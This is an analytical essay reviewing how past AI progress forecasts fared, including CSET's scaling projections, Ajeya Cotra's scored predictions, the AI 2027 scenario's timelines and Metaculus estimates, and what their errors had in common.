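*Scaling AI*, a report by Georgetown University's research center CSET, extrapolated how often models would write correct programs as computing budgets grew. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. Extending the trend gave about 80% for a billion-dollar model and 90% for a trillion-dollar one. Each tenfold increase in spending beyond $100 million would remove about a fifth of the remaining failures.

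Record pass rates were already higher than this when CSET published its report, because people had found better ways to use existing models. For example, a model that passes 75% of the time would succeed 94% of the time if it made two independent attempts and had a perfect way to pick the correct one. On those generous assumptions, doubling the inference compute beats the projected trillion-dollar model. CSET rightly concluded that ingenuity can outperform investment, and warned that small improvements might "unlock" valuable or risky capabilities.

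CSET also saw early signs that growth in the compute of the largest models was slowing. That slowdown didn't last, since Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply that compute grew fourfold a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made a similar error. It forecast a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems, but models reached 33%. The institute concluded in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

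A small gain in capability can produce a score more than twice the forecast, because scores climb quickly in the lower part of the S-shaped curve. If this test is as steep as the early version of FrontierMath, going from 14% to 33% takes about 3.6 ECI points, or roughly three months of progress, so the panel may have been only slightly wrong about the pace.

### One forecaster's record

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, has scored her own forecasts in unusually complete detail on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In December 2024, she made 11 forecasts for the end of 2025, five of them about benchmarks. She overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 model, announced about a week after she made her forecasts, raised the best score from about 2% to 24%. Using the same conversion as before, that jump equals roughly nine ECI points, or about a year of progress at the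 pace before reasoning models.

Her revenue forecast was further off. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion. Part of the error may come from a starting figure that was too low. Even so, her errors don't fit the common belief that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use.

Her median forecast for the best ECI score at the end of 2026 was 169, about one year's growth above the record at the time. Claude Fable 5.2 has since set a record of 174, so her forecast was too low, even allowing for Epoch AI's change of method. Manifold's traders did better, favouring 170–175 in April.

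OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched Fable 5.2 on the index, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. A matching score from a second company's model makes it less likely that 174 was a quirk of one model. But the models came out within ten days of each other, so their scores can't show whether the trend has steepened.

Cotra also gave a median of 24 hours for the longest METR time horizon. METR's original tasks can't reliably measure a horizon that long.

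Her predictions about particular tasks have had mixed results. She thought AI probably couldn't write a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. That looks wrong after OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem and its 722 manuscripts. She also doubted that AI would match top players at the strategy game *Slay the Spire 2*. That prediction looks safer, since the best models are still far behind top players at the highest difficulty of the original game.

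### Did AI 2027 come too early?

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a largely accurate history of the next four years, though the Astral Codex Ten blogger was volunteering on Kokotajlo's next project at the time. Two of the misses were events that came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025. Kokotajlo also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen.

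His group's next scenario, AI 2027, came out in April 2025. In it, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents speed up AI research enough to cause an "intelligence explosion", and superintelligence follows by early 2028. His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing.

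Within a year, Kokotajlo judged that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reported in January that the group now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The dates then moved earlier again, towards the original ones. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his own median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

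The timeline in AI 2027 was probably too early, but only by about a year on Kokotajlo's current estimate. That error gives little support to people who expect no leap at all, because the scenario predicted gradual progress in 2025 and 2026 and explosive progress only from 2027.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have also moved their dates later. In July 2026, they estimated that a "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The later dates show that opinion has changed, but the forecasts stay open until the events happen or the deadlines pass.

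*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers AI's mathematical results from October 2026 and concludes that the year proved the chief executives of AI companies at least partly right. It adds that AI is further from human level in most fields outside coding and mathematics, so this conclusion applies to the fields where progress has been fastest.

### What the errors have in common

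Several forecasts were too low because forecasters extrapolated from one source of improvement while another was emerging. CSET extrapolated training budgets just as people were getting more out of existing models. Transformer recalls headlines from late 2024 that announced the death of scaling. They were based on pretraining, when reinforcement learning was about to bring large gains, and pretraining then recovered too. Anyone who now forecasts a slowdown from data shortages or rising costs has to consider what else might improve. But a new source of improvement won't necessarily appear whenever an old one runs down, and there have been too few cases to estimate how often one does.

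Forecasts of sweeping change have tended to be too early because AI models are much better at some tasks than others. A model can prove a famous theorem before it can plan a useful experiment. It can set a record on a test by being good at one thing, but to replace a company's engineers it has to be good at everything the job requires. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that many people had pushed their forecasts back as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

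Forecasters also react strongly to the latest models. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that making AI agents work would take another decade. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The statements don't strictly conflict, since agents could transform programming and still fail elsewhere. Karpathy, Patel and Kokotajlo all moved towards faster progress after seeing many of the same models, so their shifts aren't three independent pieces of evidence.

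Too few forecasts have resolved to show who is better calibrated. Even if forecasters set their medians well, three independent outcomes will all exceed them one time in eight by chance. Cotra's benchmark questions for 2025 all depended on the same few models, so they amount to fewer than five independent tests. People also remember famous hits and misses better than ordinary forecasts, so the public record is a biased sample.

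More evidence should arrive by the end of 2027. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that forecast a probability of about 6%. The slowdown Ord forecast should begin to show in 2027, and Marcus has ruled out human-level general AI through the end of that year. No outcome in 2027 would prove Pachocki wrong about his avalanche, because he said only that it could conceivably come as soon as that year.
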